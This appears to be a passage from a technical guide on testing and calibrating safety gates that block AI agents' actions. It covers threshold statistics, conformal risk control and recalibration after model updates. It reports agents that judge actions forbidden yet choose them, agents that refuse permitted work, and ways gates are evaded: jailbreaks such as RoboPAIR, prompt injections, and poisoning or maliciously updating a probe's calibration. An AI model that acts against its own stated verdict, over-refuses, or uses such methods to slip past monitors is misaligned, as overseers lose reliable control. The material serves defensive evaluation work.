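Testers who need hundreds of cases may ask a coding agent to write them. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do a similar job. In each of 291 tasks, an agent received a requirement in ordinary language, the surrounding code and a reference implementation, then wrote scenarios to run and checks to apply to the results.

The researchers ran the checks on a correct implementation, on one with a planted violation, and on at least one alternative that differed from the correct version only in ways the requirement allowed. They chose violations that the project's existing tests had missed. One language model created the violations and another confirmed them. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand and upheld the models' decisions in 98% of cases.

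| Model used by the agent | Caught the violation | Rejected a valid implementation | Right on every implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol caught the most violations but raised more false alarms than GLM-5.3, and the two were almost equal when missed violations and false alarms were both counted. A test with only planted violations would have hidden how close they were, because it can't measure false alarms.

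An agent can miss a violation because none of its scenarios triggers it, or because its checks don't detect it when it occurs. To separate the two causes, Zhong and colleagues replaced the agents' scenarios with ones known to expose the violation and kept the checks unchanged. This fixed about two thirds of GPT-5.6-sol's misses and half of GLM-5.3's. Roughly three quarters of the misses by Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro remained, which points to weak checks.

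Tests of the payment cap could miss a gate that fails to add up small transfers. If every test uses a single large transfer, the scenarios are too weak to expose this fault. If a test sends several small transfers but marks the gate as correct whenever each one is below the cap, its check is too weak, because the total may still exceed the cap.

False alarms came from checks for things the requirement didn't specify, often details the agent had copied from the reference implementation. The researchers confirmed this copying on 100 of the tasks by using the violating version as the reference. Although they had told the agents to follow the requirement and not the code, the share of tasks in which an agent judged every implementation correctly fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 caught 33% of the violations, down from 66%, and rejected the correct implementation in 31% of tasks,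 up from 4%.

A model given the gate's code and asked for tests may therefore write tests that treat the gate's mistakes as correct. Cases generated from a rule's pattern have the same weakness. Giving the model only the policy and some example actions, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did with their five agents, should reduce the risk. Zhong and colleagues always supplied a reference implementation, so their results don't show how much it would help.

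### Finding good known-good cases

Mutation testing is a poor way to find false blocks because it starts from cases the gate already accepts. If the gate blocks every email written in Welsh, no Welsh email can be a starting case, and small edits to English emails won't reveal the problem. For the same reason, the 62 correctly accepted mutants in *Bounded Loops* are limited evidence about false blocks.

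People who write gates may also overlook legitimate cases that their gates would reject. Before their mutation tests, Bhardwaj and colleagues had found six defects by reading the checkers and trying examples by hand. The gates' documentation had disclosed three of the four defects that accepted bad work, but neither of the two that rejected good work. One of those two rejected a commit message, a short note describing a code change, because it contained an exclamation mark that the convention allows. Six defects are too few to estimate a rate, but a plausible explanation is that gate writers focus on violations their rule might miss, so legitimate cases they haven't thought of don't appear in their notes or tests.

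Known-good cases should come from people who do the work and include unusual ones. For the email assistant, these could include messages in other languages, long order numbers that resemble identity numbers, and fictional personal details in a training exercise. Each case needs a label based on the policy, since someone having sent such an email before doesn't show that the policy allowed it.

### Faults in the simulated tools

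Planted violations usually run against simulated tools, which can themselves be faulty. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked tools in four agent benchmarks against the tools' descriptions. Where they could run a tool, they called it in a fresh environment and recorded the data before and after. They confirmed seven defects in 34 tools that change data. They also found a problem with one benchmark's grader.

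A tool in τ²-bench adds data to a customer's mobile plan. According to its description, it checks that the line is active, but the code for that check is disabled. Researchers used the tool to add 40 GB to a suspended line, and it billed the customer $80. They built 1,120 test runs to isolate this fault. The grader rewarded every top-up of a suspended line and failed the same run when the tool had been repaired to refuse the top-up. None of the benchmark's own reference solutions involves the fault, so it may not have affected published scores. But if someone planted this violation to test a gate, the grader would probably mark a correct block as a failure.

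The opposite can happen in MedAgentBench, which simulates a health-records system. When an agent tries to change a record, the system returns a message that the request was "accepted and executed successfully" but changes nothing. The benchmark's designers chose this simplification and explained it in their paper, but the agent doesn't see the explanation. The grader treats the request and the success message as evidence that the change took place. Anyone who tested a gate there by inspecting the records afterwards would find no damage, even if the gate had allowed every forbidden change.

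Testers can catch both problems by first running each planted violation without the gate and checking that it has the expected effect. This also shows whether the agent would attempt the violation, which Claude rarely did in Trajectory Labs' attacks.

The researchers also tested their audit tool by inserting defects for it to find, and it missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, the tool had a written requirement that covered the defect, but none of its test calls triggered the defect. The seven confirmed defects are therefore better read as a minimum. The tool also flagged two of five negative controls, which were included to test for false alarms.

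### Wrong labels and unimagined defects

Even a planted case can have the wrong label. In a *Bounded Loops* task that compared an invoice with related records, one agent changed a quantity from 50 to 50.0 and reported that the records no longer matched. The two numbers are equal, so the gate correctly accepted the invoice. If the researchers had trusted the label, they would have changed a gate that worked. They kept the case in the set and marked it as mislabelled.

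The edits that removed content caused the same problem more often. The gates at first seemed to have missed 21 of 67 violations (31%), but the researchers reviewed all 21 and found that seven were not violations. One task required that a program's tests contain no fixed waiting times, and emptying the functions had removed the waits, so the result met the requirement. Excluding those seven reduced the miss rate to 23.3%.

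That review covered only the mutants that the gates had accepted. If some of the other 46 were also mislabelled, the gates wrongly rejected acceptable work and the test counted those rejections as caught violations. As with human labels, reviewers need to check a sample of the cases where the gate and the label agree. Testers are also less likely to mislabel an edit if they first check whether the requirement demands something or forbids it, because deleting text can bring the work into compliance with a ban.

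Planted cases cover only the defects that their writers imagined. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote the tasks, the gates and the program that made the mechanical edits, so a blind spot could affect all three. Two AI agents that had not written the code later audited the software for them, and one of the faults they found concerned the reason that a gate must give when it accepts work. The software checked that the reason wasn't blank by calling a function that belonged to the reason. A gate could therefore pass the check with a blank reason whose function reported some text. The mechanical edits could not have exposed this fault, because they all changed the agent's work and the fault was in the software that handled the gate's verdict.

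## Setting the threshold for the scenario

Labelled cases can also help an operator adjust a gate. Many classifiers and model judges return a score, and the gate blocks an action if its score *s* is at or above a threshold θ. Ray's judges, for example, rate each action from 0 (clearly compliant) to 100 (clearly a violation). An email that scores 40 gets through when θ is 50 but is blocked when θ is 30. Lowering the threshold can only add blocks, so it usually reduces misses and increases false blocks.

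Changing the threshold can also change how the gate handles malformed answers from the judge. Ray's software gives these answers a score of 50, so an operator who raised the threshold from 45 to 55 to reduce false blocks would also start allowing every action that received one.

### The Neyman-Pearson frontier

Let *I* be the information available to the gate, and let φ(*I*) be the probability that it blocks an action given that information. Write E₁ for an average over violations and E₀ for an average over permitted actions. The miss rate is then 1 − E₁[φ(*I*)] and the false-block rate is E₀[φ(*I*)]. For a tolerated miss rate β, the lowest attainable false-block rate is

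roc(β) = min E₀[φ(*I*)], over all rules φ with 1 − E₁[φ(*I*)] ≤ β

Plotting this minimum for every β gives the Neyman-Pearson frontier, named after the statisticians who solved the problem in 1933. The best rule ranks each possible piece of information by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability among violations divided by its probability among permitted actions. The rule then blocks from the top of the ranking down. Suppose a judge gives only three answers:

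| Judge's answer | Share of violations | Share of permitted actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 80% | 2% | 40 |
| Medium risk | 15% | 18% | 0.83 |
| Low risk | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

Blocking only "high" gives a miss rate of 20% and a false-block rate of 2%. Adding "medium" cuts the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-block rate to 20%. Adding "low" instead of "medium" would catch far fewer violations and block far more permitted actions. Blocking "high" and a random half of the "medium" cases gives a miss rate of 12.5% and a false-block rate of 11%.

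A wrapper that rescales or otherwise combines the judge's answers can't beat this frontier, because the wrapper is one of the rules covered by the minimum. But the frontier depends on what information *I* contains. If *I* is the judge's answer, a second judge that reads the email itself has more information and may do better. If *I* is the full text of the email, no judge that reads only that text can go below the frontier, although a better judge may get closer to it.

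Extra information can't raise the minimum, since a rule doesn't have to use it, but a particular judge may fail to use it. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions, where the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorised case higher in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 56%, barely better than chance.

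Even a judge that ranks actions well can have a costly frontier. Ray also simulated a judge whose scores follow a normal distribution, with violations averaging 2.5 standard deviations above permitted actions. A random violation outscores a random permitted action 96% of the time. The frontier for that judge works out as follows:

| Miss rate | Lowest false-block rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
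| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.5% | 53% |

The 96% figure is the judge's AUC, a common summary of ranking quality. Readers can't tell from it that very low miss rates require blocking about half of all permitted work. Ray recommends stating the required operating point instead, such as a false-block rate of at most 10% at a miss rate of 5%, which this simulated judge would not meet.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled violations

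If the threshold is the highest one at which the gate's miss rate on a sample of labelled violations stays within the limit, the true miss rate can still exceed the limit, because the choice is fitted to chance variation in the sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and used each to choose a threshold with an observed error rate of at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate of at most 5%. Cross-validation, which averages results over several parts of the data, did no better.

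Ray uses conformal risk control, a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that corrects for the limited sample. As Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, explains, the original method requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the setting changes. A gate's threshold meets this condition, because raising it can never turn a missed violation into a caught one. The procedure has four steps:

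1. Collect *n* labelled violations and record the judge's score for each.
2. Choose a tolerated episode risk *d*, the acceptable probability that the gate allows at least one violation in an episode, and a horizon *H*, the largest number of actions in an episode. (Earlier, *d* stood for the detection rate.)
3. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)*d*/*H*, rounded down to a whole number.
4. If *k* is zero, block everything. Otherwise, set θ at the *k*-th smallest score.

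With *d* = 0.05 and *H* = 10, the limit on the miss rate for each action is 0.05/10, or 0.5%.

| Violations (*n*) | (*n* + 1)*d*/*H* | *k* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.5 | 0 | Block everything |
| 199 | 1 | 1 | The lowest score |
| 999 | 5 | 5 | The fifth-lowest score |

With 99 violations, even a threshold set at their lowest score is too risky, because the next violation has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring lower, which is twice the limit of 1 in 200. With 999 violations, the threshold can be set high enough that the gate misses four of them and still meets the limit.

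Adjusting the judge's threshold won't stop violations that never reach the judge. In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, allow rules let 51 of the 142 violations through without the judge evaluating them, so no threshold could have brought the gate's miss rate below 36%. Step 1 should count such violations as scoring below every threshold.

### Why the guarantee holds

Take the *n* calibration violations and one future violation, and suppose that every ordering of their *n* + 1 scores is equally likely. The gate allows the future violation only if its score is below the *k*-th smallest calibration score, which puts it among the *k* lowest of the *n* + 1. The probability of this is *k*/(*n* + 1), or less if there are ties. Rounding *k* down ensures that

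P(allow | violation) ≤ *k*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *d*/*H*

An episode is unsafe if the gate allows a violation at any of its *H* steps. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(unsafe episode) ≤ *H* × *d*/*H* = *d*

The sum doesn't require errors within an episode to be independent, but it treats every action as a violation, which makes the limit very strict for most agents. If 2% of actions are violations, as with agent A, a miss rate of 0.5% would lead to at most about one unsafe episode in 1,000, compared with a target of one in 20.

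Ray also gives a version that uses whole episodes as calibration cases and doesn't divide by *H*. An episode's score is the lowest score among its violations, or infinity if it has none, and *k* is (*n* + 1)*d* rounded down. With *d* = 0.05, 199 episodes give *k* = 10. If only eight of those episodes contain a violation, the tenth-lowest score is infinite and the gate can allow everything. This is because fewer than 5% of episodes would be unsafe even without a gate. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) includes the same case in its rule for when a language model should submit an answer. If the calibration set contains fewer than *k* wrong answers, the model submits every answer. An operator who finds it unacceptable for a gate to allow everything when personal data is involved should choose a smaller *d* or limit the miss rate directly.

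### What the guarantee assumes

The main assumption is that future violations resemble those used for calibration, so a threshold may fail if the agent, tools or attacker change. Even if none of these change, collecting enough real violations takes a lot of review. Agent B commits about one violation per 1,000 actions, so reviewers would have to read around 199,000 of its actions to collect 199 violations. Testers can use planted violations instead, but the guarantee then covers only violations that resemble the planted ones.

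As in other tests, related cases make *n* look larger than it is. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calibrates limits for individual fields of a tool call. It recommends using one case per episode when an agent produces several of the same kind.

Wrong labels matter most at the bottom of the ranking. If a reviewer mislabelled a harmless order confirmation with a score of 2 as a violation, that one label among 199 cases would set the threshold at 2, and the gate would block almost everything. One disputed label could also decide the threshold in Turan's 125-action study. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that mislabelled cases can make this kind of threshold too strict, and gives an adjusted rule. Testers who recheck the lowest-scoring violations should also recheck low-scoring actions labelled as permitted, because an overlooked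 violation there can leave the threshold too high. They also have to recalculate *k* after any correction. For example, removing the order confirmation would leave 198 cases, one too few for a 0.5% limit, so the gate would have to block everything until the testers found another violation.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The procedure doesn't limit false blocks. Ray applied it to four judges on a set of 60 tool calls, with *d* = 0.10 and *H* = 1. All four met the target on average, but the smallest judge blocked every permitted action, a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58% of them, and a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 3%.

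In a larger comparison, 23 judges scored instructions from AgentDojo, but each calibration set contained only about 17 violations. At *d* = 0.05, the procedure therefore required all 23 judges to block everything. At *d* = 0.10, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted instructions.

The guarantee is also an average over all possible calibration sets, so the miss rate at a particular threshold can exceed the limit. With independent violations and no ties, a threshold based on 199 cases has a 37% chance of a true miss rate above 0.5% and a 14% chance of one above 1%. With 999 cases, the chance of exceeding 0.5% is 44%, but the chance of exceeding 1% falls to 3%.

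Tong and colleagues give a stricter rule for anyone who needs confidence in the threshold they actually have. For a miss limit *m* and 95% confidence, the rule uses the largest *k* for which

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *m*^*i* (1 − *m*)^(*n* − *i*) ≤ 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1

The sum is the probability of seeing fewer than *k* misses in *n* violations if the true miss rate is *m*. For a limit of 0.5%, 999 violations now give the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest. At that limit, the gate must block everything if there are fewer than 598 violations. At a 5% limit, it must do so if there are fewer than 59.

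An overall limit can also hide failures on a rare kind of violation. If redirected payments make up 5% of violations, a gate could miss 20% of them and still have an overall miss rate of 1%. Rahman and colleagues found an extreme case on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. They limited the share of all fields in tool calls that an attacker had altered and the gate still allowed. A gate calibrated to keep this share below 10% achieved 2.9%, but it allowed every altered field that specified a recipient or account.

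The researchers solved this by setting a separate threshold for each type of field, which requires enough cases of each. The smallest limit that *n* cases can support is 1/(*n* + 1), so with at most 22 credential fields in a calibration set, they couldn't support a 1% limit for credentials alone. Separate thresholds also led to more unnecessary interventions. In replays of recorded runs, the gate changed or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields, up from 16.4% with one overall limit.

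### When the judge gives no score

Some judges return only "allow" or "block", so the operator has no threshold to adjust but can still choose between prompts. The simpler method in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) generates 20 prompts from training data and tests each on a separate set of violations. It keeps the prompts whose upper confidence bound on the miss rate is within the limit, then selects the one that allows the most permitted cases.

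Trying more prompts makes it more likely that one will look good by luck, so each has to pass a stricter test. To show with 90% overall confidence that it misses no more than 10% of violations, a single prompt has to catch at least 22 test violations without missing any. With 20 prompts, each has to catch at least 51.

In 4 of 12 combinations of judge, dataset and miss limit, none of the 20 prompts qualified. A second method, which rewrites prompts based on test results, found a qualifying prompt in all 12. To avoid fitting the prompts to the test violations, it reveals only limited information about each result and stops after a set number of failed checks. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on one set of prompt injections, raising the miss limit from 10% to 30% increased the share of permitted cases that the judge allowed from 58% to 86%. All the selected prompts stayed within their limits on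 a further test set, but those limits were at least 20 times as high as the 0.5% in the worked example.

### Choosing by cost or by a fixed limit

An operator can also choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the payments assistant proposes 10,000 emails to people who are not on the approved list. A missed violation costs 200 to put right, and a false block costs 2 in the user's time. The table gives the total cost at four thresholds when 50 of the emails contain personal data and when 5 do.

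| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate | Cost with 50 violations | Cost with 5 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 0.2% | 2,040 | 240 |
| 50 | 10% | 1% | 1,199 | 300 |
| 20 | 2% | 6% | 1,394 | 1,219 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 25% | 5,025 | 5,003 |

A threshold of 50 minimizes total loss when there are 50 violations. When there are only 5, the threshold that minimizes loss rises to 80, and the gate misses one violation in five. Limiting misses to 5% of violations gives a threshold of 20 in both cases, because the miss rate at a given threshold doesn't depend on how common violations are. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* illustrates the same difference between minimizing loss and limiting misses, using two overlapping groups.

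In that 2018 paper's example, one group is half as common as the other, but misclassifying it matters more. The threshold that minimizes total errors misclassifies 25.7% of this smaller group, compared with 5% for a threshold chosen to keep the group's error rate within 5%.

The fixed limit also has a cost. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 adds about 1,000 to the cost of false blocks. With 50 violations, this prevents four misses at about 250 each, slightly more than the 200 that each miss would have cost. With 5 violations, it costs about 2,500 per miss prevented.

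If the judge's scores are reliable probabilities, the operator can apply the costs to each action directly. For an action with probability *p* of being a violation, the expected cost is *p* × 200 if the gate allows it and (1 − *p*) × 2 if the gate blocks it. The gate should therefore block whenever *p* is above about 1%. Ray's version of this rule adds a term for how a block affects the agent's later proposals.

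Choosing the threshold by cost works well when losses are modest and the operator can estimate both the costs and the violation rate. A fixed limit on the miss rate is better when the harm is hard to put a dollar figure on, as with leaked medical details, or when an attacker could suddenly make violations much more common. The operator should still check the false-block rate at that limit, since users may turn off a gate that stops a quarter of their emails.

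### Fixing the criteria before the test

Whichever method the operator uses, the threshold and the pass criteria need to be final before the test begins. With a criterion of no misses in 59 violations, a gate with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the tester would also accept a single miss after seeing the result, that chance rises to 20%, even though the written criterion is still zero misses.

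In *PIER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set an explicit rule for a gate that decides whether a robot may carry out a proposed movement. Testers must document and freeze the thresholds before physical trials, and they may not relax a threshold to turn a failed trial into a pass. In one reported trial, the change in effort at a joint reached 1.384 newton-metres, just over the frozen limit of 1.350. The robot stopped and the trial didn't count as a pass. The researchers couldn't recover the trial's original records, so the trial only illustrates the rule.

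Retries can loosen a gate without any change to its threshold. In simulations with noisy sensor readings, Li and colleagues let the gate take a second reading after it refused a movement. Wrongful refusals fell from 57 to 18 out of 120, but wrongful approvals rose from 5 to 7 out of 120. Asking a model judge again after it blocks an action could have the same effect, so whoever sets the threshold also has to fix the number of retries.

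The test plan should also specify the judge's model version and prompt, how to handle malformed answers and disputed labels, the number of cases, and the highest acceptable miss and false-block rates. If the gate fails, the operator can change the threshold, but the gate then needs a new test on cases that were not used to choose the new value.

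## When a gate calibrated in one setting is used in another

A gate's error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. The conformal guarantee likewise covers only future violations that resemble the calibration cases. But operators often change the setting by adopting a gate that a vendor tested elsewhere, connecting the agent to a new tool, or replacing the underlying model.

Moving a gate to a new setting can make it unreliable in three ways. The new setting may contain kinds of violation that the gate was never good at recognising. The scores may still rank violations above permitted actions but on a shifted scale, which leaves the old threshold in the wrong place. Or the gate may receive different information about each action than it did during calibration. A new threshold corrects only for the shifted scale, so testers should find out which problem they have before adjusting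 anything.

### Comparing ranking with error rates

To tell the problems apart, a tester needs labelled examples of both violations and permitted actions from the new setting, with the gate's score for each. The tester first calculates the AUROC (called the AUC above), which is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random permitted action. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

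The tester then measures the miss rate and false-block rate at the old threshold. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

balanced accuracy = [(1 − miss rate) + (1 − false-block rate)] / 2

A gate that blocks everything has a miss rate of 0 and a false-block rate of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A gate that allows everything also gets 0.5.

Suppose the email assistant's judge gives permitted emails scores of 5 to 30 and violations 60 to 90, and the threshold is 50. After a model update, permitted emails score 55 to 70 and violations 75 to 95. The AUROC is 1 before and after, but the gate now blocks every email, so its balanced accuracy has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Raising the threshold to 72 would bring it back to 1. If the update had instead made the two groups' scores overlap, the AUROC would have fallen too, and no threshold would fully separate the groups.

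When the AUROC has fallen, the tester can rerun the same cases with the information the gate used to receive. If the ranking recovers, the change in information caused the problem, and the operator can restore what is missing. If it doesn't, the gate probably can't recognise these violations. It needs new training examples, a prompt that describes the violations, or a different judge.

Some gates return only "allow" or "block", so they have no AUROC, but comparing their error rates across the two settings can help identify what changed. A shift in scale usually lowers one error rate and raises the other. If misses rise and false blocks don't fall, the gate has become worse at telling violations from permitted actions.

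The gate needs a new test after its threshold changes, even if its AUROC is stable, because the same AUROC can correspond to different error rates. Ray found three judges with AUROCs of about 0.81 whose detection rates visibly differed at low false-block rates.

### Violations of another kind

Ray ran Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, on two sets of cases. The first was the 60 tool calls mentioned earlier, which include breaches of the email assistant's policies, prompt injections and destructive commands. The second came from AgentDojo, with ordinary user requests as permitted cases and attackers' goals as violations.

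| | Violations flagged | Permitted cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tool calls | 85% | 9% |
| AgentDojo instructions | 54% | 10% |

The miss rate tripled, from 15% to 46%, while the false-block rate hardly changed, so a shift in scale can't explain the increase. Ray attributes it to the only partial overlap between categories of harmful content and breaches of an agent's policy. For example, a request to pay a certain account contains nothing violent or hateful, and it violates the policy only if the wrong person made it.

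However, the two sets differed in format as well as in the kind of violation. The first contained tool calls, while the AgentDojo set contained bare instructions, without the tool output or earlier steps that would show where they came from. General-purpose judges also did worse on the AgentDojo set. The AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, even though its prompt asked about policy violations in general. Some of Llama Guard's drop therefore probably comes from missing context. The AgentDojo set also has only 35 violations, so the 95% interval for the 54% figure is roughly 37% to 71%.

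Results for one judge don't predict how another will transfer. Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.86 on the injected instructions of InjecAgent and 0.69 on AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly harmful tasks, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 0.91 and 0.93. An operator who adds a new kind of violation to the policy has to use cases of that kind to test the gate that will enforce it.

### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

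Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says BLOCK, Still Acts*, give an almost pure example of a misplaced threshold. They trained a probe, a small linear classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on activations recorded while the model judged whether a proposed action complied with a policy. They then applied the probe unchanged to activations recorded while the model was choosing its next action.

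| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, old threshold | Balanced accuracy, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.997 | 0.521 | 0.924 |

For Qwen, every unsafe case scored higher than every safe one, but the old threshold could not separate them because all the scores lay on the same side of it. The researchers kept the probe's weights fixed and changed only the threshold. In each of five rounds, they set the threshold using 24 recorded states from 12 scenarios and tested it on 96 states from 48 other scenarios.

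These results were selected from particular layers of each model, and the test didn't hold out whole families of scenarios. A stricter test held them out and also removed telltale words such as ALLOW and BLOCK. Its best AUROCs were 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. A probe used on new kinds of scenarios as well as a new task may therefore rank cases less accurately, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

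The study also shows why an agent's own verdicts can't replace a gate. When asked to judge 60 forbidden but feasible actions, Gemma correctly answered "block" every time, but when it had to choose a next action, it favoured the forbidden one in all 60 cases.

### Updates to the underlying model

A probe's threshold can also become wrong when the model it reads is updated, even if the gate itself stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model whose activations the probes read with a later public version, without changing the probes or thresholds. They count a probe as having failed closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and as having failed open if the rate falls by at least half.

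| Type of update | Failed closed | Failed open | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from a base model to its instruction-tuned version | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Mostly between versions of an instruction-tuned model | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The second group used a different data mix and input format, so the gentler updates may not be the only reason for its lower failure rate.

In the worst fail-closed case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe that failed open read Mistral-7B-Instruct. When the researchers updated that model from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons, and a published set of AUROC-based criteria for spotting outdated probes would have passed all of them.

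Operators can detect most of these failures without new labels. They run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the new scores. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the share above the threshold *T* is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution beyond (*T* − μ)/σ. For example, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update moves the mean to 0.5, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above it, and the probe flags about 3.4%, more than double the original rate, so it has failed closed. Across many layers of the models in the first group, this check detected 92% of the failures, compared with 2% for a rule based on the AUROC, and raised no alarm in 90% of the other cases.

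The repair took just as little work. Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts and moved the threshold until it again flagged 1% of them, which returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the first group. But the stored prompts need protection from tampering. The new threshold lies near the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores, so an attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts can push it above almost every score. When the researchers tried this, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

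Testing harmless prompts also can't reveal a loss of detection that leaves their scores unchanged. The researchers trained malicious updates that each lowered the scores for a single category of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten percentage points without triggering either the AUROC rule or the check on harmless prompts. A set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed the loss, although the researchers designed that check after seeing the attack results. An operator should therefore keep some labelled violations of each important kind, as well as the permitted cases.

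### The same gate at another stage

Moving a gate to another point in the agent's work can change the information it receives. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six gates on agents that carry out tasks in a simulated house, using 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe instructions disguised with five jailbreak methods. One of the gates was Llama Guard 3 Vision, a version of Llama Guard that can also take images. It checked the user's instruction at the perception stage and the agent's resulting list of steps at the planning stage.

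With text alone and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, Llama Guard wrongly stopped 2.68% of the safe tasks (about 8) at the perception stage and 18.39% (about 55) at the planning stage. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a low-level plan look riskier out of context. For example, "slice" or "turn on" may seem more dangerous in a list of robot commands than in a request to make dinner.

The share of attacks that the gate never stopped at the planning stage also rose, from 40.3% to 48.3%. Since both kinds of error increased, a stricter threshold can't be the whole explanation. The rise in misses may be smaller than it looks, because the count includes attacks that the planner answered with a harmless plan. The share of attacks that ended in the harmful outcome rose only from 17.7% to 20.2%.

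The effect also depended on the attack. One method rewrites a harmful instruction in innocent words, and the gate let through 67% of these at the perception stage but 52% at the planning stage, where the physical steps were visible. With RoboPAIR, which uses a language model to refine its prompt over several rounds, the share let through rose from 16% at the perception stage to 42% at the planning stage. An operator who expects both attacks could check both the instruction and the plan, but would then have to calibrate the two checks together, since their false blocks can add up.

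Giving the gate more information didn't reliably help. With GPT-4o as the planner, adding the robot's camera image to the planning-stage check reduced false alarms from 21.7% to 11.7% but raised the share of attacks that got through from 44% to 66%. This is consistent with the image making the gate more lenient, but one would need the underlying scores to tell whether a new threshold would recover the loss. Wang and colleagues think the ordinary household scenes in the images may have diluted the signs of an attack.

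### When permission changes but the action doesn't

Some facts that decide whether an action is permitted are not in the action at all. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, built a test around this, with 1,000 families of four tasks. The tasks in a family share the same tools and a similar workflow, but vary in whether the request looks risky and whether the agent may carry it out. A family for the email assistant could look like this:

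| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Send a supplier a new meeting time | Send a supplier the staff rota, which lists reasons for sick leave |
| Looks risky | Send Dana's medical details to the company's insurer, which is on the approved list | Send a supplier the staff's medical records |

A gate that reacts only to how risky a request looks would handle the meeting time and the medical records correctly, so it would appear to work perfectly if the calibration set contained only cases like those two. It would then fail in a department that regularly writes to the insurer, or in one that sends out rotas.

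The right verdict on a message can also change over time. If the insurer leaves the approved list, the same email about Dana becomes a violation. A judge that receives only the message would give it the same score as before, and no threshold could allow the email before the change and block it afterwards, so the gate needs the current list. In the benchmark, the deciding facts include who authorised the action, who owns the data and where the result will go, and some of them emerge only while the agent is working. A gate that never receives tool results, like the judge in auto mode, may not have those facts, and a judge that does receive the facts may fail to use them.

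Most of the benchmark's results are for agents without an added gate. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. The remaining 71.3% isn't a false-block rate, because it includes tasks the agent tried to do and failed. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, completed 4.6% of the permitted tasks that looked risky and did badly on the easy ones too. Each family therefore includes a permitted task that looks routine, which helps distinguish inability from excess caution.

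Yang and colleagues also tested GuardAgent, a gate that writes code to check each tool call, on four agents. It made all four safer on the forbidden tasks that looked routine. But three of the four completed fewer of the permitted tasks that looked risky, and GPT-5.5's completion rate fell from 28.7% to 18.2%. Language models generated the tasks and scored the results, though people who checked the contrast between the two kinds of task confirmed it 98% of the time.

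### When to recalibrate, and how small a check can be

A gate needs recalibration when a change could affect its scores, the information they are based on, the kinds of action the agent proposes, or which actions count as violations. It doesn't need recalibration if, for example, only the frequency of violations changes, because both error rates stay the same.

| Change | What may go wrong | First check |
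|---|---|---|
| New version or prompt for a model judge, or a new version of the model that a probe reads | The threshold, and sometimes the ranking | Rescore stored permitted actions and labelled violations |
| New model for the agent, with a gate that reads only text | Unfamiliar violations or phrasing | Label a fresh sample of the agent's proposals |
| New tool, or a new place for the gate | Missing information, and violations specific to the tool | Run planted violations and known-good cases through the full system |
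| New policy | Labels that no longer match the policy | Relabel the affected cases and rerun them |
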